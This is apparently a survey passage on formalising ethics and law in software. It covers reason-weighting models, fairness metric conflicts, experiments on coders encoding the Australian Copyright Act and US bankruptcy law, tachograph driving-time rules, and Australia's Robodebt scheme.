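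Nobody has measured this weight, and it isn't clear what a measurement would involve. The weight also depends on the scales the coder chose. If the coder doubled every benefit score by rating benefits out of 10 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 1.5 to 3, although nothing about the father or his daughter had changed.

### Reasons for and against eating a cake

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, presents a more flexible model. Each reason counts for or against an option and has a default weight, which other considerations can increase, reduce or cancel. In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece wants it. Your niece stole a toy from another child earlier that day. Your mother then releases you from the promise, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft.

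| Reason | Option it affects | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | Eating it | +2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | Eating it | +2 | +2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Giving it away | +3 | +3 |
| She would enjoy it | Giving it away | +2 | +2 |
| She stole a toy | Giving it away | −3 | −1 |

At first, eating the cake scores 4 and giving it to your niece scores 2. Afterwards the scores are reversed, so you should give it away. The model captures how a release removes all the force of a promise, while regret only reduces the force of a complaint. But Alcaraz and colleagues simply chose the weights for the example.

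In other cases, a genetic algorithm finds the weights. It tries several sets, keeps those that reproduce the most known verdicts, and combines and changes them to produce new sets. It was tested on computer-generated cases, built from random networks of reasons with hidden weights. After learning from 200 cases, it predicted the verdicts in another 300 and was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and more than 80% of the time with 100. In a separate experiment, every consideration was given the same weight, and the model was still right 62% to 73% of the time, depending on the formula for combining weights.

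The method therefore relies heavily on people to supply knowledge of which facts count for or against which options. The experiments also assume that the right answer comes from weighing reasons in this way, since that is how the computer generated the cases. Accuracy stayed above 90% when Alcaraz and colleagues gave each training verdict up to a 40% chance of being replaced with a random one. But shared prejudices are not random, and if everyone supplying the verdicts gave too little weight to keeping confidences, the algorithm would learn to do the same. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on real-world data and that it is not ready for use.

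Zhong and colleagues classify evaluations by whether they measure computational efficiency or ethical performance, and by whether they use formal or empirical methods. Ethical performance can mean agreement with a moral standard or with people's actual judgements. Singh used formal methods to test agreement with Kantian principles, and Alcaraz and colleagues used experiments to test agreement with verdicts they had generated themselves, but neither evaluation could show that its standard was wrong.

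### What a single scale leaves out

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, discuss a program that must decide whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a social media site. The picture shows a naked child, who is now an adult, and is an important record of the horrors of war. Removing it might protect dignity and privacy, while keeping it preserves historical truth. These values may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit.

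If each option gets a single score, either one is better or they are equal. But if keeping and removing the photograph were exactly equal, a small improvement to one option, such as a clearer caption, should settle the matter, and few people would think it did. Baum and Slavkovik show how much the result depends on the way values are combined. Counting favourable features gives keeping the photograph a score of 2 and removing it a score of 1, while scoring each option by its most decisive feature can give both the same negative score.

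A program that scores only results ignores intentions. It gives the same score to a neighbour who reveals a secret to get someone medical help and one who reveals it out of spite, if the benefits and harms are the same. If the program counts everyone equally, it gives a father no more reason to help his own child than a stranger's. A coder can give more weight to the agent's own child, but the same outcome then gets different scores depending on who is acting.

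Acts beyond duty are also difficult to represent. The model of Alcaraz and colleagues permits only the options with the highest total and forbids the rest. A dangerous rescue is therefore required if it scores higher than staying home, forbidden if the danger brings its score below that of staying home, and optional only if the totals are equal. Standard deontic logic can represent the rescue as optional, but not as better than staying home.

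Many of these omissions have technical remedies. Baum and Slavkovik allow a program to keep separate scores for different values and distinguish an option's score from whether it is permissible. A coder could permit every option that scores above some threshold, so that a rescue could be better than duty requires. But someone would have to choose the threshold, as someone had to choose the weight given to a confidence.

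### Three theories and one drone

In *Embedded ethics* (2018), Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier encode three moral theories and apply them to a military drone sent to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone can destroy it, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory in danger, or it can continue its mission, which would save the factory but leave the civilians to be harmed.

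The third theory in the comparison, the doctrine of double effect, allows an act with harmful effects under three conditions. The act itself must not be bad, the harm must not be the means of achieving the good, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the good.

| Encoded theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
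| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the program compares harms and benefits |

The doctrine of double effect rules out blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. This treats the loss of a machine much like the sacrifice of a person. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether a machine should be expected to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

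The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on a technical choice, the rule for comparing harms with benefits. In this example, harming the civilians is assumed to be proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. One rule requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, so saving the factory is enough. Another requires each benefit to have at least one harm proportionate to it, and destroying the launcher fails this test because no harm is proportionate to saving the drone.

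The other verdicts also depend on what Bonnemains and colleagues entered. Both acts are acceptable under the deontological encoding because they classified both as good. The utilitarian encoding gives no verdict without their ranking of people above goods. That ranking makes any harm to a person outweigh any loss of goods, so a bruise would count for more than the loss of the factory. They acknowledge that this can lead to questionable conclusions. They left out virtue ethics because they considered it more complex, and they assumed that the agent never wants harm instead of representing intention.

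The table therefore can't show what the three theories imply in general. Another utilitarian could count the deaths that might follow from losing the factory. But Bonnemains and colleagues reasonably argue that formalising the theories helps locate the subjective choices. Someone who objects to the utilitarian verdict can point to the ranking of people and goods instead of arguing about utilitarianism as a whole.

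### Asking people for the answer

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by collecting and combining many people's views. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Zhong and colleagues describe, gathered more than 40 million decisions about accidents involving autonomous vehicles. Other researchers have used its data to guide machine decisions.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that relying on people's collected views moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to ask for them and how to combine them. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the Moral Machine website described people by categories such as young or old and athletic or obese, which steered visitors towards choosing by those categories.

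The method used to combine people's answers can decide the result even if everyone agrees on the question. Suppose three people assign weights of 1, 1.4 and 3 to the father's confidence. The median is 1.4, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so the robot tells his daughter. The mean is 1.8, so it keeps quiet. A majority vote would also lead it to tell her. The three people have not chosen between these methods, and a vote on the method would need its own counting rule.

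Sometimes a decision should be left to the individual. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block nude images. Applying the average view of all users would override that person's choice about their own phone. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject collective decisions, but they want designers to state and justify the moral assumptions behind them.

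### When fairness measures conflict

Zhong and colleagues leave algorithmic fairness out of their survey, but it provides a particularly clear example of a conflict between formal measures. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Four rates describe how it performs for a group:

- p, the base rate, is the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend.
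- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the proportion of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed how they are related:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions alone. It has a surprising consequence when two groups reoffend at different rates. Take 1,000 people from each group and a program with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

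| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A.

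Equalising the false-positive rates creates another difference between the groups. If the court raised group B's false-positive rate to 20% and kept its false-negative rate at 20%, the program would flag 160 people in group B correctly and 160 wrongly, so only half of its flags there would be right. If the court lowered group A's false-positive rate to 5% and kept its positive predictive value at 80%, the program could correctly flag only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

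The theorem shows that these three measures cannot all be equal across groups when the groups' base rates differ and the program correctly flags some reoffenders but wrongly flags some other people. It also applies to a human judge who sorts defendants into two categories. It doesn't show that fairness is impossible, which measure matters most, or whether courts should use such predictions.

Andrew Selbst and colleagues, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), argue that a mathematical measure cannot capture the full meaning of fairness, which depends on procedure and context and is open to dispute. For instance, two dismissals may have the same result for the employees, but the law may forbid only the one made for a discriminatory reason. They also warn against assessing a program apart from the people who use it. A program with equal error rates across groups can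 still lead to unequal error rates in court if judges follow its advice for some defendants and ignore it for others.

Defenders of formal measures can reply that nobody would have seen the conflict clearly without the formula. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that a program called COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores were about equally predictive for both groups. The formula shows that both claims can be true at once, although they appeared to refute each other. A court can also use it to calculate how much one measure must worsen for another to improve.

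This reply is convincing about the choice between error rates, but it doesn't answer the objection of Selbst and colleagues, because the equation can compare only what someone has expressed as a rate. A court could use it to calculate how many more people a lower threshold would wrongly flag, but the equation has no term for whether a defendant can challenge the score.

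## How coders' choices change the law they translate

The legislature decides what a statute's rule should be, so a coder who encodes the statute doesn't have to choose a moral theory. But the coder still has to decide what the words mean, and the program then applies that one reading to everybody. This happened when Australia's Robodebt system billed people for welfare debts they didn't owe.

Early projects treated interpretation as a minor matter. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) point out that the Imperial College team reported little difficulty resolving ambiguities in the Nationality Act. A team that encoded British welfare law in 1987 didn't regard accuracy as critical to its experiment. More recently, researchers have given several coders the same passage of law and compared their code.

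### Decisions hidden in short phrases

Section 31 of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 defines copyright in a literary work as the exclusive right to do certain things, such as "to reproduce the work in a material form". This phrase has no subject, so a coder choosing atoms for it has to supply a person. The coder also has to turn "exclusive" into two rules, a permission for the owner to reproduce the work and a prohibition on anyone else doing so. Both rules use an atom such as "the person reproduces the work in a material form". If the coder wrote only the permission, the program would not identify copying by other people as a breach.

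Coders must also decide how finely to divide the text. Section 40 allows fair dealing with a work "for the purpose of research or study", which could be one atom or two. Witt and colleagues prefer two, because an Australian court has considered research and study as separate questions. They generally advise coders to start with small atoms, which are easy to combine later. Jason Morris, who also works on encoding law, disagrees in a blog post, *ICAIL 2021*. He argues that whether "car in a park" should be one atom or two depends on which questions people will ask and which facts they will have. His view seems right for section 40, where either purpose is enough. One atom gives the same result as two, provided the person entering the facts knows what both words cover.

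The scope of "and" and "or" can change the result more directly. Bankruptcy in the US does not cancel debts for "fraud or defalcation while acting in a fiduciary capacity". Defalcation is roughly a failure to account for money held for someone else, and people act in a fiduciary capacity when they are entrusted with someone else's affairs. With F for fraud, D for defalcation and C for fiduciary capacity, the phrase could mean F ∨ (D ∧ C) or (F ∨ D) ∧ C. A trader who defrauded a customer but held no position of trust would still owe the debt after bankruptcy on the first reading, but not on the second. Four independent two-way ambiguities produce 16 readings. Burdon and colleagues cite a two-sentence provision that had 48.

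To encode a cross-reference, the coder has to look elsewhere in the text. Section 31 also gives a copyright owner rights over adaptations, which cover "any of the acts specified in relation to the first-mentioned work". If a playwright adapts a novel, the novel is the first-mentioned work, and its copyright extends to performing the play. An encoding with a single atom for "the work is performed in public" can't distinguish a performance of the play from a reading of the novel.

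Finally, a coder may turn an open list into a closed one. Section 36 deals with people who authorise others to infringe copyright. It gives three matters that a court must consider, such as the person's power to prevent the infringement, but introduces them with the word "include", so the list is open. If a coder treats the three matters as a complete test, the program cannot take account of a fourth that a judge would think important.

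### Three coders and one Copyright Act

Witt and colleagues tested how much such choices vary. In late 2020 they asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the Copyright Act in Turnip, working up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. In the first week, the coders worked separately on the exceptions for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They began the second week by agreeing on a list of atoms in a two-hour meeting, then worked separately on the sections that define copyright and infringement.

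The researchers measured the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average number of atoms in each. In the first week, one coder used 60 atoms and another used 47. Their similarity was 11.54%, so they shared about six atoms. The third coder shared almost none with either of them, so the average for the three pairs was only 4.27%. After the meeting, the average rose to 57.64%, but the similarity of whole rules rose only from 0% to 1.01%.

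Many of the differences were only in spelling. The comparison treated two atoms as different if one coder had used a capital letter or written "the" and the other had not. Witt and colleagues therefore standardised the names and repaired some rules that would not run. This raised average similarity to 39.62% for atoms and 16.85% for rules in the first week, and to 84.86% for atoms and 38.72% for rules in the second.

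Other differences could affect the outcome of a case. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders made it obligatory to consider the matters they listed, but the third left out the obligation operator. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print for this subsection, only one coder includes how much of the work someone copied. The other two may have overlooked it or put it in a separate rule.

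Encodings that look equivalent can behave differently. For the right to rent out sound recordings, one coder wrote a general rule and a stronger exception for computer programs, while another wrote a single rule with the extra condition "not a computer program". Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound. But unless someone states that a novel isn't a computer program, the single rule gives no answer about its audiobook, whereas the version with the exception gives the owner the right.

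Merging the encodings can create new errors. To reconcile different treatments of "research or study", Witt and colleagues suggest a rule under which the purpose is research or study if any of eight atoms is true. One atom is that a person lecturing in a course of study produced the work. But the exception depends on why someone copies a work, not on why its author wrote it. Under the merged rule, a company selling copies of a lecturer's notes would count as acting for research or study, although it would still have to show that its dealing was fair.

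### Shared names and shared meanings

With only three coders, one person's habits can change the averages a great deal. Witt and colleagues gave the coders different provisions each week so that familiarity with the text would not explain any improvement, but the second week's provisions may have been easier for the coders to encode the same way.

Morris objects that the main result is unremarkable, since people who have just agreed on a list of atoms will naturally use the same atoms. He also doubts that the rise in rule similarity shows much more, because rules are made of atoms. A rough calculation supports him. If each rule contains three atoms, and two rules match only when all three atoms do, then raising each atom's chance of matching from 40% to 85% raises the share of matching rules from about 6% (0.4³) to about 61% (0.85³). The actual rise after standardising the names was smaller,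 from about 17% to 39%, so shared names could account for all of it.

Morris's more fundamental complaint is that the experiment never established whether the coders interpreted the law the same way. Two people can both use the atom "the dealing is fair" but mean different things by "fair", or they can write different code that gives the same answer in every case. He would have told the coders what the law was supposed to require and then tested whether their programs produced the right results.

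### A stricter method

Agreement between coders still has practical value, because encoding is slow and large statutes therefore need teams whose work fits together. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint, reports anecdotally that a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of law a day.

The preprint proposes a four-step method. Coders first build atoms from the grammar of each sentence, using patterns such as subject, predicate, object. For example, "Copyright subsists in the work" becomes Copyright_Subsist_Work. They then identify what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, arrange the atoms into if-then rules, and write these rules in defeasible deontic logic.

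To test the method, the researchers trained eight law students in Dhaka and split them into two groups of four. Both groups encoded sections 31, 32 and 36 of the Australian Act while the researchers monitored them. The students then encoded the exceptions from the earlier experiment, plus section 46, on their own. The researchers compared the encodings twice, first as written and then counting differently worded atoms and rules as matches if they meant the same thing.

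| Experiment | Atoms as written | Atoms after adjustment | Rules as written | Rules after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first week | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| 2020, after agreeing atoms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Follow-up, on their own | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Follow-up, monitored | 88.9% | 97–98% | 86.7% | 97–98% |

The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, where coders worked without help on mostly the same sections. The follow-up's scores are clearly higher, even though the students were not native English speakers and had less coding experience. But the follow-up compared groups of four, whose members can correct each other's odd choices. The adjustments also differed, since Witt and colleagues mainly tidied up names and syntax, while the later researchers matched meanings by hand.

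Monitoring seems to have made a larger difference than the method. Without monitoring, the similarity of rules as written fell from 86.7% to 18.05%, but the provisions also differed. The monitors may have passed on their own reading of the law along with the method.

If that reading is wrong, the groups will agree on a mistake. One of the preprint's own examples shows how this could happen. Section 31 defines copyright with the qualification "unless the contrary intention appears", which in a definition ordinarily means that the word may have another sense elsewhere in the Act. The preprint encodes it as a rule that no copyright subsists in a work if a contrary intention appears. Two groups that copied this rule would score 100% for similarity, although both would have mistaken a qualification about the word's meaning for a condition that prevents copyright from subsisting.

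### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) compared programs with the law. They asked fifteen teams to build a tool that would tell members of the public whether bankruptcy could cancel their debts. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, who were advanced students or recent graduates. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience. Every team finished before the five-hour limit.

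The teams encoded extracts from section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lists debts that survive bankruptcy. The extracts covered debts from fraud and similar wrongs, family support such as child maintenance, and money owed for education. Bankruptcy can still cancel educational debts if repayment would cause "undue hardship".

No one disputes that the law considers each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan must still pay the child support but may be able to cancel the loan. Only two of the fifteen tools handled this correctly. Some teams thought anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Several believed people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right, but thought it was what the text meant.

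"Undue hardship" requires more judgement. Most US courts use the Brunner test, under which debtors must show that repaying the loan would leave them without a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

| Result | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
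|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete advice about combinations of debts | 8 | 5 |
| Left users to interpret "undue hardship" | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored the hardship exception | 1 | 0 |
| Used a stricter test than the courts do | 0 | 5 |
| Sent users to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The law students all recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but no team without a law student did. Most of the law students still thought a computer needed sharp categories, so they tightened the test. Several replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. One tool asked whether users would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges allow debtors more than that, including small pleasures such as keeping a pet, so someone with a good case might give up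 after using the tool.

Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a public website offering legal advice. When Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks without legal training could use it to decide cases, 15 of the computer scientists agreed, but none of the law students did. The law students thought the tools left out too much for that purpose, yet most would have released them to people who couldn't afford a lawyer and might have no way to check the advice.

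### Why a lawyer on the team was not enough

In most mixed teams, the law student interpreted the statute and the computer scientist wrote the program. They often had trouble explaining their work to each other, so five of the six pairs wrote an outline or drew a diagram of the questions. These documents left out things a lawyer would take for granted. In one flowchart, the path ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, so the tool never asked about child support or student loans. Other outlines didn't specify what to do when a user had several kinds of debt, so the programmer had to guess.

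Once the outline existed, programmers tended to follow it even when their partner suggested a change. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they left the tool as it was. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, which both partners regarded as a technical job.

In the mixed team that got the structure right, by contrast, the law student read out passages from court decisions and the programmer asked questions about them. The law student also learned how the program was organised and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code. In the only successful team without a lawyer, one programmer looked up the section, found a consumer organisation's explanation and talked the other out of a misreading. Two successes are too few to establish a cause, but in both teams members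 questioned each other's understanding of the law.

Escher and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat mistranslation as endemic to legal software. Their evidence is strongest for settings like the one they studied, such as hackathons and small charities, where inexperienced teams work quickly. They caution against applying their findings to companies that have spent decades refining tax software. The study is also too small to show whether adding a lawyer reduces structural errors a little or not at all.

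Better testing could have prevented many of the errors. Three kinds of debt have only eight possible combinations, including no debts, so a team could have tried them all in a few minutes. Escher and colleagues found the faults similarly, by inventing debtors with different debts. But whoever runs the test has to know the right answer. A programmer who thinks that owing child support bars people from bankruptcy won't notice the error when the tool turns them away. It would probably have helped more to have the lawyer write the test cases than draw the flowchart.

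Overly strict tests are harder to detect because the lawyers chose them deliberately. Escher and colleagues suggest studying whether encoding generally makes vague laws harsher. Their experiment involved only one vague phrase, so it can't settle this. But the law students tightened that phrase on the grounds that computers need clear boundaries, and the same reason could apply to many other phrases.

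### Encodings as maps

Some changes to the law are mistakes, but others are needed to make it usable. Huggins, Witt and Burdon (2024), in *Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation*, explain the second kind by comparing encodings to maps, an idea they take from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. No flat map can show the round Earth without distortion. The Mercator projection preserves angles, which helps sailors steer, but it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, so it is a bad map for comparing the sizes of countries.

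Huggins and colleagues apply four concepts from map-making to encoding:

- **Scale** concerns how much the coder includes. An encoding might cover only an Act, or also the regulations and guidance that go with it.
- **Projection** is the unavoidable conflict between the strict logic of a program and the interpretive reasoning that people use when they apply rules.
- **Symbolisation** concerns what the coding language makes prominent. Turnip, for instance, has symbols for obligation and permission, so it draws attention to duties and rights.
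- **Orientation** reflects the purpose of the encoding, the needs of its users and the values of the people who wrote it.

Huggins and colleagues encoded Australia's ePayments Code, a voluntary code of conduct for consumer payments such as cash withdrawals and card purchases. They designed the encoding to inform consumers and found that it would need changes for any other purpose. A bank checking its own compliance, for example, would probably want more detail about its internal procedures than a customer would. They therefore recommend that coders record their choices, so that others can review them and judge whether the encoding suits a new use.

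Comparing encodings to map projections explains why there may be no single best encoding of a law. It also supports Morris's view that the right size for an atom depends on the questions people will ask. But cartographers can calculate how much a projection enlarges Greenland, and nobody has a similar formula for the distortions in an encoding. People could also use the comparison to excuse mistakes. An encoding that doesn't ask a debtor about student loans gives wrong advice to anyone who has them, so the omission is an error rather than a distortion that suits some other purpose.

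### Checking code against the courts' reading

To separate acceptable simplifications from mistakes, a coder needs some standard of what the law means. Witt and colleagues take theirs from the courts. They distinguish technical validation, which checks that code follows the rules of the programming language and the team's conventions, from "legal alignment", which brings it closer to the meaning that courts would give the statute. Their procedure follows the approach that Australian courts use:

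1. Read the provision and identify its main terms and conditions.
2. Read it in the context of the whole Act, including definitions, and consult permitted outside material such as court decisions.
3. Consider what Parliament was trying to achieve.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the courts' general presumptions, for instance that laws don't operate retrospectively.
5. Return to the text and begin to encode it.
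6. Test the code on cases where the correct result is known.

A simple provision, such as the section under which "Parliament" also refers to the state and territory legislatures, may need only the first three steps before coding begins. For harder provisions, Witt and colleagues found it useful to draw up tables of links to definitions and other statutes. When a term such as "sufficient acknowledgment" needed human judgement, coders put an asterisk in the description of the atom and referred the user to the case law. They did only preliminary testing against decided cases, so the experiment doesn't show how much the full procedure improves accuracy.

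Witt and colleagues accept that some difficulties would remain. Whether a newspaper sufficiently acknowledged its source depends on the facts of each case, which nobody can settle in advance. Courts may also reinterpret a provision in a new case. Australian coders can't ask a court to approve their reading beforehand, because the constitution lets federal courts hear a matter only when someone's right, duty or liability is at stake. An encoding therefore remains one interpretation of the statute, however carefully the team prepares it.

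Morris thinks this gives the courts too large a role. People apply laws every day without waiting for a judge, and he considers an interpretation authoritative if everyone agrees on it. He would have the team choose an interpretation openly and test whether the code matches it. In practice, the two approaches are similar because both depend on test cases with known answers. They differ more when people disagree about the law, because a team following Morris's approach may choose an interpretation that the relevant court rejects.

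A team that followed the legal alignment procedure when building a bankruptcy tool would find both tests for undue hardship and learn that the court's location determines which one applies. The tool could then ask where a debtor lives and explain the test that applies there. But it couldn't predict with certainty whether a judge in Boston, where courts consider all the circumstances, would find a debtor's hardship undue.

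## Connecting rules to facts: vague terms, measurements and proxies

A bankruptcy tool that contains the right hardship test still can't apply it until someone enters whether the debtor has a minimal standard of living. Every encoding depends on such input. If a distant weather station reports rain that never reached the industrial area, even a correct encoding of the area's wet-weather speed limit will lead to a fine for a driver doing 50 on a dry road.

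Someone or something has to set each atom to true or false. This can go wrong because the words of the rule don't settle the case or because nobody has the facts. Often a machine can't measure what the rule is about, so its designers choose a quantity it can measure as a proxy.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He later said that general words like "vehicle" have open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A word has open texture if its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to some cases nobody foresaw. The drafters of a park rule in 1958 had no view about delivery robots, and studying the word "vehicle" won't show what they would have decided.

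Vagueness is a different problem. "It rains" is vague because mist gradually becomes drizzle and then a downpour, with no sharp point at which rain begins. Coders know this scale in advance, so they can choose a threshold in millimetres per hour. The threshold will be arbitrary for cases close to it, but they can apply it consistently. A threshold works less well for open texture, because nobody knows which scale will matter for machines that don't exist yet. If a coder had defined a vehicle as any motorised object that weighs more than 30 kg, the park would now have to admit most electric scooters and turn away a disabled visitor's mobility scooter.

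Sometimes the meaning of a rule is clear and only the facts are uncertain. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it takes evidence to establish whether one was in the park last night. Instruments reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. The EU's 2016 technical rules for tachographs, *Construction and functional requirements for recording equipment*, which the UK has kept, allow the displayed speed to be wrong by up to 6 km/h. A lorry whose display shows 38 km/h could therefore be doing 32 km/h, which is within the limit of 35 km/h.

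Witt and colleagues also list vagueness and uncertain facts as separate difficulties for coders. A coder can reduce vagueness before the program runs, but if facts are missing, the coder can only decide what the program should do without them. That decision, like the use of negation as failure, determines who has to prove which facts.

### What a tachograph counts as driving

Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that terms can cause trouble even when they don't seem to have open texture. Their example is "driving time", which the EU regulation on drivers' hours expressly defines. They note that the difficulty of calculating drivers' hours with tachographs has already led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany.

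A tachograph can't measure driving directly, so it uses motion as a proxy. Under the technical rules, a vehicle counts as moving once its motion sensor has sent more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds. The tachograph then logs "driving" automatically. When the vehicle stops, the tachograph switches to "work", and the driver can change this to "rest" by hand. If the driver does so within two minutes, the rest counts from the moment the vehicle stopped.

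The motion sensor can't distinguish a driver waiting at a red light from one dozing in a lay-by. Unless the drivers select something else, the tachograph records both as working. Joosten and Montoya García make a similar point about traffic jams, where a minute at a standstill isn't really rest, although a minute spent stretching outside the cab might be. Drivers can separate these cases by selecting "rest" by hand, but only if they are honest and remember to do it. Otherwise, the tachograph may record time in a jam as rest or a nap as work.

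The EU regulation defines driving time as the driving activity that the tachograph records, or that the driver enters by hand in certain circumstances, so the EU has written the proxy into the law. This makes it much harder to argue that the tachograph is wrong about the driver at the red light, if the question is driving time in the legal sense. The record can still be a poor guide to how tired a driver is.

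Joosten and Montoya García recommend that a regulation state which observable quantity stands for a legal term when an instrument can't observe what the term refers to. They still think motion is a poor proxy for driving.

### Turning seconds into minutes

The tachograph monitors activity by the second but records it by the minute, so it needs rules for minutes that contain more than one activity:

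- If the minutes immediately before and after are both driving, the whole minute counts as driving.
- Otherwise, the minute counts as whichever activity has the longest continuous stretch within it. If two stretches are equally long, the later one counts.

Suppose a lorry in slow traffic moves for 20 seconds, stops for 21 and moves for another 19. It has moved for 39 of the 60 seconds, but its longest continuous stretch is the stop, so the minute won't count as driving unless the minutes before and after it both do.

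The result also depends on when each minute begins. The technical rules require tachographs to use UTC, the international time standard. UTC includes leap seconds, which keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. In 2024, Joosten and Montoya García reported that all tachographs used UNIX time, which ignores leap seconds, and that the two standards were 27 seconds apart. They describe a five-hour pattern of activity that counts as rest on UNIX time but as driving on UTC.

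Suppose, for example, that a tachograph records five hours of alternating 30-second periods of rest and driving. Each rest period begins exactly on a UTC minute, and UNIX minutes begin 27 seconds before UTC minutes.

| Clock | Contents of each minute | How the minute counts | Record after five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTC | 30 s rest, 30 s driving | Driving, because the later of two equal stretches counts | 5 hours of driving |
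| UNIX | 27 s driving, 30 s rest, 3 s driving | Rest, because it is the longest stretch | 5 hours of rest |

The driver actually drove for two and a half hours, but the UTC record shows five hours of driving without a break, which is illegal, and the UNIX record shows none.

Joosten and Montoya García call this driving pattern artificial, but they also cite an analysis that found real differences of around 8% in recorded driving time between the two clocks. On a nine-hour driving day, that would be about 43 minutes, which could easily determine whether the day was legal.

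### Robodebt

The EU adopted its proxy by law. In Australia, a government department adopted one that the law did not allow.

Australian law required welfare benefits to be calculated from what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid. The scheme took each person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a period. For many people this was the whole financial year, according to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. The scheme then compared the resulting fortnightly figure with the income the person had reported.

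If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. The department treated anyone who didn't provide enough information as owing a debt. It could collect the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

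Before the scheme began, officials had reason to doubt that it was lawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that under the law, benefits depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required, and it didn't mention averaging. The government expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

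An administrative tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases. By the end of 2016 the scheme was also under heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. The government nevertheless continued it for almost three more years, then announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. That month a class action began, and the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed.

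The Federal Court approved a first settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, to stop pursuing certain people for invalid debts, and to accept declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, followed in August 2022. It found that the department's use of averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. When the Commission reported in July 2023, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

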